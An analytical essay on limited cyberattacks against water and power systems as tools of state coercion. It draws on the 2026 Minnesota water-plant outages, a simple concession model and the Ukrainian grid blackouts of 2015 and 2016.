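# Demonstrative attacks on power and water systems as instruments of coercion

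## What a demonstrative attack on infrastructure is

A demonstrative attack on infrastructure is a limited attack on a power grid, water supply or similar system whose main effect is to show what the attacker could do. Most recent examples are cyberattacks, and many observers have interpreted the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 as demonstrations. Analysts usually treat such attacks as a form of coercion, in which the attacker hurts a country slightly so that its government will fear something worse and change course. It is far from obvious that governments change course in response, or that a brief outage moves them more than a small strike with bombs, missiles or drones would.

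On Monday 27 July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reported that residents drew on a storage tank while crews took manual control of the pump, and that normal flow resumed within a couple of hours. Hackers had shut down the plant's controls and targeted more than 30 other water systems in the state at about the same time. No known demand came with the outage. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, reported that three days later neither the state nor the FBI had publicly named a culprit. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that it looked like "a shot across the bow from Iran". If he was right, the attacks were meant to send the American government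 a message, but outsiders could only guess at its content.

### Coercion, deterrence and compellence

Coercion means getting a target to choose what the coercer wants by threatening or inflicting harm, while leaving the target able to refuse. An army that shells the suburbs and waits for the mayor to surrender is coercing him, whereas one that storms the city is taking it by force. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, by the security researcher Miguel Alberto Gomez, starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 phrase "the threat of damage, or of more damage to come". A demonstrative attack depends almost wholly on the threat of more damage, because two hours without a water pump is a nuisance that would move a government only if it expected worse.

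Deterrence is coercion meant to keep a target from starting something. Compellence is coercion meant to make it do something, or stop something it has already started. Threatening to black out a country if it enters a war is deterrence, while threatening to do so unless it leaves the war is compellence. Gomez notes that the political scientist Alexander George preferred the narrower term "coercive diplomacy" for responses to what an adversary has already begun, and that many recent writers just say "coercion". The broad word suits infrastructure attacks because the same outage could serve either purpose. An Iranian hacker might stop a pump in Minnesota to deter new American strikes on Iran or to compel an end to the current ones, and nobody could tell which from the outage alone.

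Threats can also work by punishment or by denial. Punishment hurts something the target values until holding out no longer seems worth it, as when a cabinet sues for peace because its cities are being bombed. Denial makes the target's plan fail, as when a mined harbour stops an invasion fleet from sailing. Attacks on town water supplies are nearly always punishment, and civilians bear it. Braun's reading of the July attacks includes a slight element of denial, because he thought Iran was showing that it could cut off water to military sites and data centres, and a base cannot operate for long without water. However, an attack on the treatment plant of a small town in farming country is weak evidence for that reading.

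### Proof of capability and proof of resolve

A threat has to persuade the target that the attacker has both the capability to carry it out and the resolve to do so despite the consequences for itself. Gomez considers both hard for the target to judge, especially resolve, because the attacker may be grandstanding, lack support at home, or have backed away from earlier threats.

A successful intrusion is fairly direct evidence that an attacker can carry out that particular intrusion, but not that it can do anything harder. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), described the victims as "very low-hanging fruit", small utilities whose controllers were on the open internet with default passwords. A hacker who can get into those may be unable to get into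 a large city's grid. Attackers also differ a great deal in skill. The Tech for Humanity Lab (2026), a research group at Virginia Tech, found that Russian state hackers run sustained and technically sophisticated campaigns against industrial controls, while pro-Russian groups outside the state act opportunistically and with limited means. A government may not be able to tell from one stopped pump which kind of attacker it is facing.

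The same attack is even harder to interpret as evidence of resolve. The attacker has shown that it will cross some line, but it has also stopped well short of serious harm, perhaps to keep further damage available as a threat, or perhaps because it feared retaliation. Its willingness to carry out a low-risk, deniable attack is weak evidence that it would take action that would start or widen a war.

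### Five steps from hidden access to open war

Demonstrative attacks fall in the middle of the range of actions a coercer might take. The list below runs roughly from the quietest to the most violent.

1. *Hidden pre-positioning* is gaining and keeping secret access to a system so as to disrupt it later. American officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, their name for a China-linked group that, McLaughlin writes, has burrowed into American infrastructure and could use its access in a conflict over Taiwan.
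2. *Brandishing* is showing or hinting at a capability without causing damage. In June 2026 Handala, a group that the US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry operates, breached the California Water Service. As Udinmwen (2026), in *5GB of stolen Cal Water data are now publicly available*, reported, the group claimed that it had chosen not to disrupt the water.
3. A *demonstrative attack* interferes with the system itself, within limits. On the morning of the Braham outage, hackers changed settings at the sewer department of Cape May, New Jersey, so that staff could not reach the controls remotely, and then did nothing further. According to Security Affairs' *Iran-Linked Hackers Target More US Water Infrastructure in New Jersey and Alabama*, the disruption lasted about 12 hours and the city's water kept running.
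4. A *limited kinetic strike* is a small physical attack with bombs, missiles or drones, held well below what the attacker could do. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a single Syrian air base in one night, in answer to a chemical attack, and then stopped.
5. A *sustained campaign* keeps up the harm over weeks or months. In their 2026 war with Iran, American and Israeli forces struck nuclear facilities, petrochemical plants, railways and bridges, as TechRadar reported.

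An attacker can skip steps, and one step can turn into another. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, by Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, traces some of the access behind the July attacks to January 2025. That access was pre-positioning until the hackers used it to attack. Hidden access can also become a threat when the victim finds it and says so publicly, because people may then start to fear it whether or not the intruder wanted them to.

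An attacker can brandish a capability it does not have. Hackread's *Handala Hacking Group Claims Breach of California Water Service* quotes Sean Malone of the security company BeyondTrust, who saw nothing in the published evidence to support Handala's claim that it could shut off water. He said the group had reached a billing database and a server that corrects GPS positions, neither of which controls water treatment or supply. He thought Handala's boast that it had shown mercy was itself the operation. A demonstrative attack is harder to fake, which is the main reason an attacker might prefer it.

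A demonstrative cyberattack differs from a limited kinetic strike in its means, and either can do more harm. A hacker who floods a pumping station may do more damage than a drone that hits an empty yard. A fair comparison would need cases with roughly equal harm, which are rare. War makes the comparison harder. The Free Press Journal reported that Handala presented its California breach as retaliation for American airstrikes on reservoirs at Sirik, in Iran. Hitting a reservoir could count as a limited strike in peacetime, but in the middle of a bombing campaign, no one can separate Iran's response to Sirik from its response to everything else.

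### Operational technology, and why the water came back

Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Unlike a break-in on an office network, a break-in on these systems can open a valve, stop a motor or overfill a tank. In a waterworks, much of the technology consists of small industrial computers that read sensors and send instructions to the machinery. Much of this equipment is decades old. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that operators cannot update it at will, because the manufacturer has to certify each fix and the plant may have to shut down while engineers install it. Many utilities have also connected it to the internet so that a small staff can monitor several sites remotely.

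An outage can be short because a pump is separate from the computer that controls it. An attacker who sends a stop command or locks operators out of their screens has usually left the pump in working order, so somebody can drive to the site and run it by hand. OPB's *Oregon drinking water system accessed in recent cyber attacks* (2026) gives an ordinary example from an Oregon water district, whose staff use online systems to adjust flow rates and reservoir levels quickly and make the changes manually if those systems fail. Stored water also gives workers time to restore service. In Braham, the water tower supplied the town while workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant, which took about 90 minutes according to the mayor in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Power grids have far less storage, so homes lose power at once, but crews can often close the breakers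 by hand.

Such attacks can still do harm. A water tower empties if the outage continues, and OPB notes that a loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Officials in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed during the same wave of attacks. An attacker who damages the machinery itself, or disables the devices that keep it within safe limits, can cause longer-lasting harm.

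A short outage is hard to interpret as a message because it may show either that the attacker held back or that it tried to do as much damage as it could and a skilled local crew limited the effects. CSIS leans towards the second explanation, crediting manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding or contamination.

### Intended and perceived signals

The label "demonstration" usually comes from observers. An intended signal is what the attacker means to convey, and a perceived signal is what the target's decision-makers take from the event. Either can exist without the other. A government may miss a warning that an attacker worked hard to send, or see a warning in the actions of a hacker who was only looking for unsecured systems.

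Experts disagreed about the July attacks in this way. Joe Slowik of the intelligence company Dataminr told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the attackers wanted to say "we can hit you too". In the same article Alex Orleans of Sublime Security, speaking of Iranian cyberattacks generally, said that Iran hopes to turn the American public against the war and that the hackers also want to impress their superiors. Michael Crean of the security firm SonicWall thought he was watching somebody "run their proof of concept", which sounds more like a test. Shah, at CSIS, doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks. She writes that the regime is fractured and the war has damaged its communications, so middle-ranking operators or a faction hoping to wreck negotiations could be responsible. Washington was not the audience if the hackers were performing for their bosses, while a faction trying to sink the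 talks would have wanted an angry American response.

On 12 August McLaughlin reported that no group had taken credit for the attacks. CyberAv3ngers, a group that American officials link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, has since claimed responsibility in a statement on the messaging service Telegram. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal* quotes the group as saying that "our intention in attacking Minnesota was only to warn". CSIS describes the attacks as both a warning to the United States to back down and retaliation for attacks on Iranian infrastructure and on the city of Minab.

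That is better evidence of intent than most such cases provide, but it is still weak. Groups like this one habitually exaggerate what they have done, and they can claim afterwards that a lucky break-in was meant as a message. The phrase "back down" doesn't specify an act or a date. A hacking group's Telegram posts also don't establish what the Iranian government wanted. An order, an intercepted conversation or a specific warning issued before the attack would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see any of these.

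A government that doesn't want to respond to a threat can choose not to acknowledge it in public, which is easy when the attack is anonymous. President Trump blamed Democratic officials in Minnesota for the attacks, but the state's governor rejected the charge. Shah suggests that Trump may have done this deliberately to keep the attacks from looking like escalation while talks with Iran went on, though she may be reading too much into it.

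### Four tests of whether it worked

Gomez lists what successful coercion requires: a clearly communicated threat, consequences that make giving in the better choice, a credible coercer, and assurance, meaning that the target has reason to believe it won't be harmed if it complies. Most of these depend on what officials think, so it is easier to use the historical record to answer four questions about what happened afterwards.

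*Did the target learn who carried out the attack and what they wanted?* The first depends on attribution, the work of establishing who was responsible, and the second requires a demand specific enough to obey. A government may know one without the other. If officials strongly suspect Iran but have no clear idea what Iran wants done, they can blame Iran but don't know what to concede.

A government's change in behavior in the attacker's favor counts as compliance only if it follows the threat and is hard to explain otherwise. In a war or a long dispute, there are always other explanations, and governments also hide concessions. Successful deterrence is even harder to identify because it consists of something not happening.

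*Did the target retaliate or escalate?* An attack that gains nothing and provokes heavier retaliation leaves the attacker worse off. The public record is incomplete here too. Shah expected the United States to answer the July attacks privately, with its own cyber operations, so the lack of a public response is only weak evidence that a target held back.

Demonstrative attacks differ in whether the attacker keeps its capability afterwards. Firing a missile as a warning leaves the rest of the arsenal as useful as before, but a cyberattack may show the defender which vulnerability to fix. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's paper, a demonstration can also expose more than the software. The paper's example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Its discovery would have alerted Iran to the spy network that had helped deliver it.

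The last test is easier to apply if we separate a particular way into a system from the general ability to find another. American agencies responded to the July attacks by urging utilities to take their controllers off the internet and change default passwords, which closes that way in at any utility that follows the advice. But CyberAv3ngers was still able to come back. On 4 December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that the group had begun a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes.

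Doing better on some of these tests can mean doing worse on others. For example, an attacker who stays anonymous is harder to retaliate against and may keep its access longer, but the target then doesn't know whom to give in to.

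## What theories of coercion predict

Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that harm influences a government only while the attacker can still choose whether to inflict it. Most later writing on coercion starts from this argument. A kidnapper can trade a hostage's safety for ransom only while the hostage is alive, and a government cannot undo past damage by giving in. Schelling applied the point to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. In his account, the United States wanted to influence the survivors in Tokyo, who had to decide whether to expect more bombs. The Americans had almost none left, but Japan's leaders could not know that.

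By the same reasoning, a larger demonstration is not always more effective. It may be more convincing, but it also inflicts some of the harm that the attacker could otherwise have threatened. If the attacker loses the capability by using it, even a convincing demonstration leaves them with nothing to bargain with.

Schelling thought it was harder to make a target change course (compellence) than to keep it from acting (deterrence). A deterrent threat can stand for years while the target carries on as before, so the target can comply without visibly giving in. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can delay indefinitely. The coercer must also make clear how much compliance is enough and assure the target that complying will prevent the threatened harm. An unexplained outage gives the target no deadline and no indication of how much compliance is enough. Schelling's theory therefore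 predicts that such an outage is more likely to make a government hesitate before taking a new step than to make it abandon an existing policy.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A government that is bluffing can make the same threat as one that means it, so a serious government has to prove itself by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A government *sinks costs* when it uses up resources it can't recover, for example by mobilising troops. It *ties its hands* when it makes sure it will suffer later if it backs down, as a president does by issuing a public ultimatum that voters will remember. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. Those who tie their hands do better on average but run a greater risk of war, because they have made it harder to retreat. Real leaders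 do sometimes bluff, which Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle for the model.

An outage that is easy to cause and to deny shows little resolve, through either sunk costs or tied hands. If the July hackers got into American waterworks through default passwords, as Gaudette suggested, the attack took little money or effort, and a group unwilling to fight could have done the same. They didn't tie their hands either, since an anonymous attacker can back down without embarrassment. Risking retaliation could also show resolve, but attackers seek deniability largely to avoid that risk. The outage is therefore mostly evidence of capability. A public claim of responsibility adds some evidence of resolve, though perhaps not much, because CyberAv3ngers staked its own reputation on Telegram and the Iranian government did not stake its own.

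Limited kinetic strikes usually show resolve better than anonymous cyberattacks do. Missiles cost money, pilots run risks, and a government that fires from its own ships can hardly deny the attack, so its leader will look weak if the target defies him and he does nothing. A drone strike by a proxy force that says nothing about it is more like an anonymous outage, because the government behind it can deny involvement. The difference in resolve that Fearon's theory predicts therefore depends partly on whether the attack is open or deniable, and only partly on whether it uses explosives or code.

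A coercer could try to show its capability and resolve by giving up one of its cyber tools. In *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (2016), Neuman and Poznansky imagine a coercer that privately sends the target's leaders a demand, along with the details of a flaw in their systems that they had not found. The target can then repair the flaw, so the coercer loses something that took time and skill to prepare. Neuman and Poznansky call this burning a vulnerability. They think the target would infer that the coercer's remaining tools are at least as good as the one it gave up, and that it cares enough about the dispute to make that sacrifice. Revealing a more damaging flaw would suggest that more was at stake.

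A coercer with only one good flaw to exploit could reveal it in a demonstrative attack and hope to pass for a stronger one, so the attack does not prove that the coercer has a larger arsenal. Neuman and Poznansky answer that only states with large and varied arsenals can spare a flaw for this purpose, but how much a state gives up depends on how useful the flaw still was. Perkovich and Levite (2017) point out in *Conclusions* that cyber weapons may work only for a short or uncertain time, because routine maintenance of the target's systems can make them less effective. A coercer that expected to lose its access next month would give up very little by revealing it today, and the target would have trouble telling that this was the case.

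Their proposal also counts against demonstrative attacks. In the version with the letter, nothing breaks, and the target's leaders can give in without the public knowing. An actual outage hurts citizens, who may then press their leaders to retaliate. If Neuman and Poznansky are right, a hacker is more likely to win a concession by writing to the government than by stopping its pumps. They don't expect even the letter to achieve much. They write that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout, though a government might yield on a smaller interest.

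### Revealing an access without losing it

In *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a study for the US Defense Department, the economist Martin Libicki (2013) examined how a country could advertise its cyber weapons so that others would fear them. His most obvious method, quoted in *Hacking for Changing Could Revealing Cyber Capabilities Prevent Cyber War* (Harris 2013), is to break into an enemy's system, "leave a calling card, and hope it is passed forward to national decision-makers". To work as a threat, the display has to show that the country has the capability, that it might use it in particular circumstances, and that the result would do serious harm.

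A calling card shows little more than that the attacker can get in. Breaking into a system is much easier than making it fail, according to Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a magazine summary of the same study. To disable a system, the attacker has to understand what makes it fail and keep its administrators from noticing and quickly repairing the damage. A calling card may still frighten a target that cannot tell the difference between getting into a system and being able to disable it. A demonstrative attack gives better evidence of the ability to disable, but mainly for the system it hit, because a cyberattack depends on the software, layout and management of one system. A country with missiles, by contrast, can use them against anyone within range, as Libicki (2018) observes in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*.

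Harris quotes Libicki's judgment that brandishing cyber weapons is "no panacea" and is unlikely to make deterrence succeed where a country lacks the will to fight or the ability to attribute attacks. In his 2018 article, Libicki described one way brandishing could backfire: a country that keeps advertising its cyber weapons may lead adversaries to conclude that it has ruled out anything more forceful. An attacker that shuts down water pumps might likewise persuade its target that it will do nothing worse.

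A more basic difficulty is that threatening an attack can make it harder to carry out, because the attack depends on secrecy. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that writers on cyberwar had assumed hackers would gain from attacks because they were able to carry them out. In his account, an attacker who wants to make the threatened harm believable has to tell the target about its vulnerabilities, which the target can then fix.

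Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that a cyber threat detailed enough to convince the target also tells its engineers enough to patch or reconfigure their defences. If the threat is vague, the target cannot distinguish it from a bluff. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Nuclear weapons largely avoid this problem. Soviet leaders could parade missiles through Red Square because knowing about a missile does very little to help anyone stop it. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are much better for winning a conflict than for warning an opponent.

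They allow several exceptions. Ransomware works when the criminals ask for less than the victim would spend to investigate or reinstall its systems. A state with a reputation for skill may make others wary even after they have closed the routes it used. And some intrusions are hard to remove quickly, for instance when the attacker has hidden hardware in components that are difficult to reach, so the attacker can reveal its access and still use it for a time.

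Water and power controls probably come closer to that last exception than an office network does, because fixes take so long to install. But staff can often disconnect the controls and work by hand. Libicki cites a later chapter in which Lindsay and Gartzke argue that targets can generally escape an unbearable cyber threat by disconnecting. He adds that every year a target loses more by disconnecting, because more depends on the connection.

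The cost of protection also limits what an attacker can demand. Libicki reasons that, in the long run, a cyber threat can be no more frightening than the labour, money and inconvenience needed to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. If a country could secure its small waterworks for a few hundred million dollars, it would be foolish to abandon an important foreign policy instead. Libicki notes, however, that the people who would pay to avoid blame for an attack may not own the networks. A national government may be willing to spend twice what the fix costs and still have no reliable way to get a private or municipal operator to install it. This seems to be true of American water systems, which thousands of separate utilities run. It gives an attacker more leverage over Washington than the low cost of a fix such as a password change would suggest.

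In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long examined secret military capabilities more generally, using evidence from American programmes of the late Cold War. They argued that the choice to reveal or conceal a capability depends largely on whether the state has substitutes for it and how well the adversary could respond once it knew. A state can reveal a capability that it can replace or that the adversary can't counter, but should hide a unique one that the adversary could easily counter.

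Applied to infrastructure, this means that a hacker with access to 40 poorly protected waterworks loses little by using one of them, while a hacker with a single route into a national grid that took great effort to build should save it for a war. Demonstrations should then mostly use access that is easy to gain and replace. A demonstration shows the target the least that the attacker can do, but that minimum will be low whether the attacker has a great deal in reserve or nothing. Strong attackers therefore have trouble proving their strength, and weak ones benefit because they can pass for strong.

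Demonstrative attacks may become more attractive as access becomes easier to gain. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes the modest record of publicly known cyber operations mainly to a shortage of expert labour, which he expects AI to ease. An attacker that could quickly develop another way into a system would lose less by revealing the one it already had.

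### Identity and interests

Gartzke sees anonymity as a drawback for a coercer and asks, "How does one surrender to no one in particular?" A demand might come from a group that had nothing to do with the attack and could not repeat it. He notes that even vandals sign their work, since otherwise they get no credit for it. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan similarly wrote in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that cyber coercion needs attribution to be effective.

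*Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski, 2018) treats claiming an attack as a decision that depends on the attacker's aims. A spy is better off keeping quiet. A state that wants a concession has reason to take credit, and it can do so privately, so that the target knows whom to deal with and neither government has to posture for its public. Hacktivists and militant groups often want an audience, so they have more reason to claim attacks publicly. The absence of a public claim is therefore poor evidence that the target received no message.

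Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, objects that this discussion treats who the attacker is and what it wants as one question. A coercer can hide its identity, but it has to reveal some of its interests, because the target can't comply without knowing what change in behaviour the coercer wants. Blagden's example is Stuxnet. Iran did not need forensic evidence to suspect the United States, Israel or one of their allies. All of them had an interest in the security of America's partners in the Middle East, so Iran could threaten that interest without knowing exactly which government was responsible.

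Blagden uses the distinction to argue that victims can deter anonymous attackers, but it also helps explain how a victim might concede to one. For a concession to make sense, the target has to know the attacker's interests, but not strictly its identity. Suppose that several states and hacking groups all want the United States to stop bombing Iran, and one of them shuts down a pump in Minnesota. Washington could satisfy all of them by ending the bombing, without finding out which was responsible.

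Guessing interests from an attack can go badly wrong, however. Blagden discusses false flags, such as a Russian attack on American forces in Asia that seems to benefit China and so provokes the United States into striking China. A similar problem arises if Shah's rogue faction was behind the July attacks, because an American concession would have given the faction a reason to attack again.

Knowing who attacked it also helps a target judge what else the attacker can do, whether the attacker has carried out earlier threats, and whether it would keep a promise to stop. A government that lies about ending its attacks usually puts its other dealings with the target at risk, whereas an unknown hacker has no such dealings to lose. A target could in principle concede to an attacker it cannot identify, but it would have less reason to expect anything in return.

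Blagden's argument doesn't cover an outage that comes with no demand, because he says it is a contradiction to coerce without revealing the desired change. By that standard, the attack on Braham was an attempt at coercion only to the extent that American officials could work out what the hackers wanted them to do, either from the surrounding war or from a private message.

### Scholars' doubts and officials' hopes

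Borghard and Lonergan asked whether cyber operations can meet the ordinary conditions for coercion, the four that Gomez lists, and concluded that cyber power is weak when a state uses it alone. They saw more promise in wearing down an opponent's forces, blocking its plans or cutting off its leaders than in punishing civilians or slowly raising the risk to them. A brief attack on a town's water belongs with the less promising strategies.

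Many people in government expect more from cyber coercion than scholars do. *Minding the Gap?* (Lonergan, 2025) compares the academic literature with American policy debates from the mid-2010s to 2024. According to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026), she found that many practitioners remain optimistic about coercing others through cyberspace and tend to overestimate adversaries' ability to coerce the United States in the same way. She warns that such mistakes could make rivalries less stable. For instance, officials who expect a blackout to break their own country's will may treat a minor intrusion as the start of one.

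Some theorists think coercion is the wrong frame. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) mentions cyber persistence theory, whose supporters hold that cyberspace rewards exploitation more than coercion. In their view, states gain by steadily taking advantage of weak systems and have little need to bargain over them. If they are right, observers will sometimes read a message into intrusions meant only as theft, practice or preparation.

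The sceptics may also be holding cyber operations to too high a standard. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) point out in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* that coercion routinely fails whatever the tool. President Obama's "red line" did not deter Syria from using chemical weapons, and President Trump's "fire and fury" warning won no nuclear concessions from North Korea. Years of sanctions achieved little against North Korea or Iraq in the 1990s. Germany's bombing of London failed, and the United States dropped millions of tons of explosives in Vietnam and still lost.

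This correction is useful because a low success rate for cyberattacks means little without a rate for bombs or sanctions for comparison. But it doesn't show that all these tools are equally poor at coercion. Lonergan and Poznansky themselves consider cyber operations especially problematic because they are hard to attribute, they are difficult to announce in advance without losing access, and their effects are mostly mild and reversible.

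The two argue that leaders keep using them because the alternatives look worse. A hacking operation lets a president act without sending troops or risking a large war. But if the target concludes that the attacker chose a computer intrusion to avoid greater losses and risks, it will doubt that the attacker would accept them later. The restraint that makes a demonstrative attack attractive may therefore make the threat behind it less believable.

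Libicki argues that cyber threats should also work less well than kinetic ones because the effects of a cyberattack are hard to predict. This is partly because the pain depends on how long recovery takes, which neither side may know beforehand. Leaders tempted into aggression tend to be optimists, who can tell themselves that the hack will fail or that their engineers will quickly repair the damage. They would find it harder to believe that about an air raid. If two threats carry the same expected harm, the more predictable one should therefore deter more.

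Very small strikes may be an exception. Libicki writes that a cyberattack would look trivial next to NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia but might stand out beside a single cruise missile strike like the one on Sudan in 1998. The comparison with a small strike matters most for demonstrative attacks, and his reasoning does not settle it.

### A worked example

A small model makes it easier to see how these arguments fit together. The target has received a demand and has to choose whether to concede or refuse. Five quantities matter:

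- *k* is the chance that the attacker can still do great harm.
- *r* is the chance that it would do that harm, if able, after a refusal.
- *a* is the chance that it would do the harm, if able, even after a concession.
- *H* is the size of the harm.
- *C* is the cost of conceding.

If the target refuses, it can expect harm of k × r × H. If it concedes, it pays C and can still expect harm of k × a × H. Conceding is the cheaper choice when k × r × H is greater than C + k × a × H, which rearranges to:

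**k × (r − a) × H > C**

The difference r − a is what the target gains by conceding. The inequality leaves out the harm from the demonstration because, as Schelling points out, the target's decision now cannot change harm it has already suffered.

The numbers below are invented and serve only to show what happens when one variable changes. H is 100 throughout.

| Situation | k | r | a | C | k × (r − a) × H | Target's choice |
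|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 8 | Refuses |
| After a demonstration | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 32 | Concedes |
| The target repairs the weakness | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 16 | Refuses |
| The target takes restraint for fear | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 16 | Refuses |
| After a limited kinetic strike | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 32 | Concedes |
| The strike also angers the public | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 40 | 32 | Refuses |

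Before any attack, the target doubts that the attacker can do much, so the threat has a value of only 8, less than the loss of 20 from conceding. The demonstration changes only k, which raises the value of the threat to 32, and the target concedes. In this simplest case for demonstrative attacks, the target already believes that the attacker is willing and needs to learn only that it is able.

The repair case shows the effect of Gartzke and Lindsay's objection alone. The target uses what it learned from the attack to lower k to 0.4, and the value falls to 16. With these numbers, the attacker needs k to stay above 0.5, so it can withstand a partial repair but not a good one. Green and Long's argument implies that an attacker with many other ways in would lose less.

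The table leaves out the cost of the repair. If the target repairs and refuses, it loses that cost plus an expected 20 in harm (0.4 × 0.5 × 100). If it concedes without repairing, it loses 20 from the concession plus an expected 8 in harm (0.8 × 0.1 × 100), or 28 in total. The target should therefore repair and refuse if the repair costs less than 8. Above that, it loses less by conceding. This is a version of Libicki's ceiling, and it shows why an attacker would prefer systems that are slow and expensive to fix.

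In the fourth row, the target makes no repairs and fully accepts that the attacker is capable. But because the attacker stopped early and stayed anonymous, the target concludes that the attacker fears a real fight. This lowers r from 0.5 to 0.3, and the value again falls to 16, so a demonstration can fail as a threat even when it fully convinces the target of the attacker's capability.

The limited kinetic strike raises r to 0.7 because the attacker has openly done something dangerous. But looking more determined helps a coercer only if the target also believes that complying will end the attacks, and a country that has just been hit has more reason to doubt this. In this example, the strike therefore also raises a to 0.3. The difference between r and a is still 0.4, so the strike is worth 32, the same as the demonstration.

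The last row changes only C, the target's loss from conceding. The strike enrages the public, and giving in would now do the leader heavy political damage, so C rises to 40. The threat is as strong as before, but the target refuses. With these numbers, the target refuses whenever C is above 32.

The model also covers anonymous attacks that make no demand. If the target does not know what would satisfy the attacker, no concession will make further harm less likely, so r equals a and the left side is zero. The attacker then has no coercive power in this sense, however much harm it could do.

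The model simplifies real decisions. It leaves out retaliation, which might reduce the attacker's capability or start a war that neither side wanted. It also treats the target as one decision-maker who knows its own estimates, while a cabinet would argue over k and r and might never agree. A single event can also change several of the quantities at once. A blackout in which patients died could raise C as much as a missile strike, even if the hackers had meant it to be mild.

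## The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016

Hackers cut electricity to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again in December 2016. Both outages ended within hours. The 2015 attack was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. Ukraine had been at war with Russian-backed forces in the Donbas since 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. Investigators have worked out in some detail how the attackers cut the power, but they know much less about the attackers' motives.

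### December 2015: three regional utilities

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three regional electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an American government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, reports that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers. The intruders also broke into three other organisations but did not disrupt their operations. A fuller version of the alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), counts more than 50 affected substations. The operators' keyboards and mice stopped working, and they could only watch on their screens as the intruders controlled the grid.

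The attackers then tried to slow the repair. They wiped computers, ruined communication equipment in the substations and cut the backup power to some of the companies' own data centres. They also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) suggests that the calls were more likely meant to frustrate customers, who could not find out what was going on, than to hide the extent of the outage from the operators.

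Crews switched to manual operation, and power returned in one to six hours, depending on the area. The companies had no plan for an attack of this kind, but ICS-CERT credited the quick recovery to their experience of running the grid by hand. It warned that American utilities depend more on automation. The control systems remained damaged after power returned, and more than two months later all three companies were still operating under constraints.

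Ukraine's energy ministry put the undelivered electricity at 73 megawatt-hours, about 0.015% of the country's daily use. That may be too low, but even if all 225,000 customers had lost an average of one kilowatt for six hours, the total would have been less than 0.3%. Lee and colleagues rated the effect on the national power system as low, but noted that the companies would probably call it high or critical.

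### December 2016: one transmission substation

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation serving part of Kyiv lost power. It belonged to Ukrenergo, which runs the country's high-voltage transmission network. OT Security Notes' *Industroyer* (2026), a set of university course notes, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts for an hour, roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption. That is about 200 megawatt-hours, or 0.04% of a day's national use. If both this figure and the ministry's are right, the second attack kept more electricity from customers than the first, although it hit only one substation and ended sooner.

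In 2015 people had opened the breakers by remote control, but the 2016 attackers used a program, known as Industroyer or Crashoverride, that could send the commands itself. It was the first known malware built to attack a power grid. In *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security firm Dragos, called the attack's direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the software could have done.

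### What the attackers may have wanted

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton concluded that the 2015 attackers most likely wanted to send a message to the Ukrainian government. According to SecurityWeek's *Ukraine Power Grid Attacks Part of a 2-Year Campaign*, the firm's researchers connected the blackout to at least 11 attacks on Ukrainian electricity, railway, media, mining and government organisations since May 2014, but had only circumstantial evidence that Russia was responsible. The pattern suggests an attempt to put pressure on the Ukrainian state as a whole. But if the blackout was a warning, one would expect the attackers to tell Kyiv, publicly or privately, what to do or stop doing. No such demand has come to light for either blackout.

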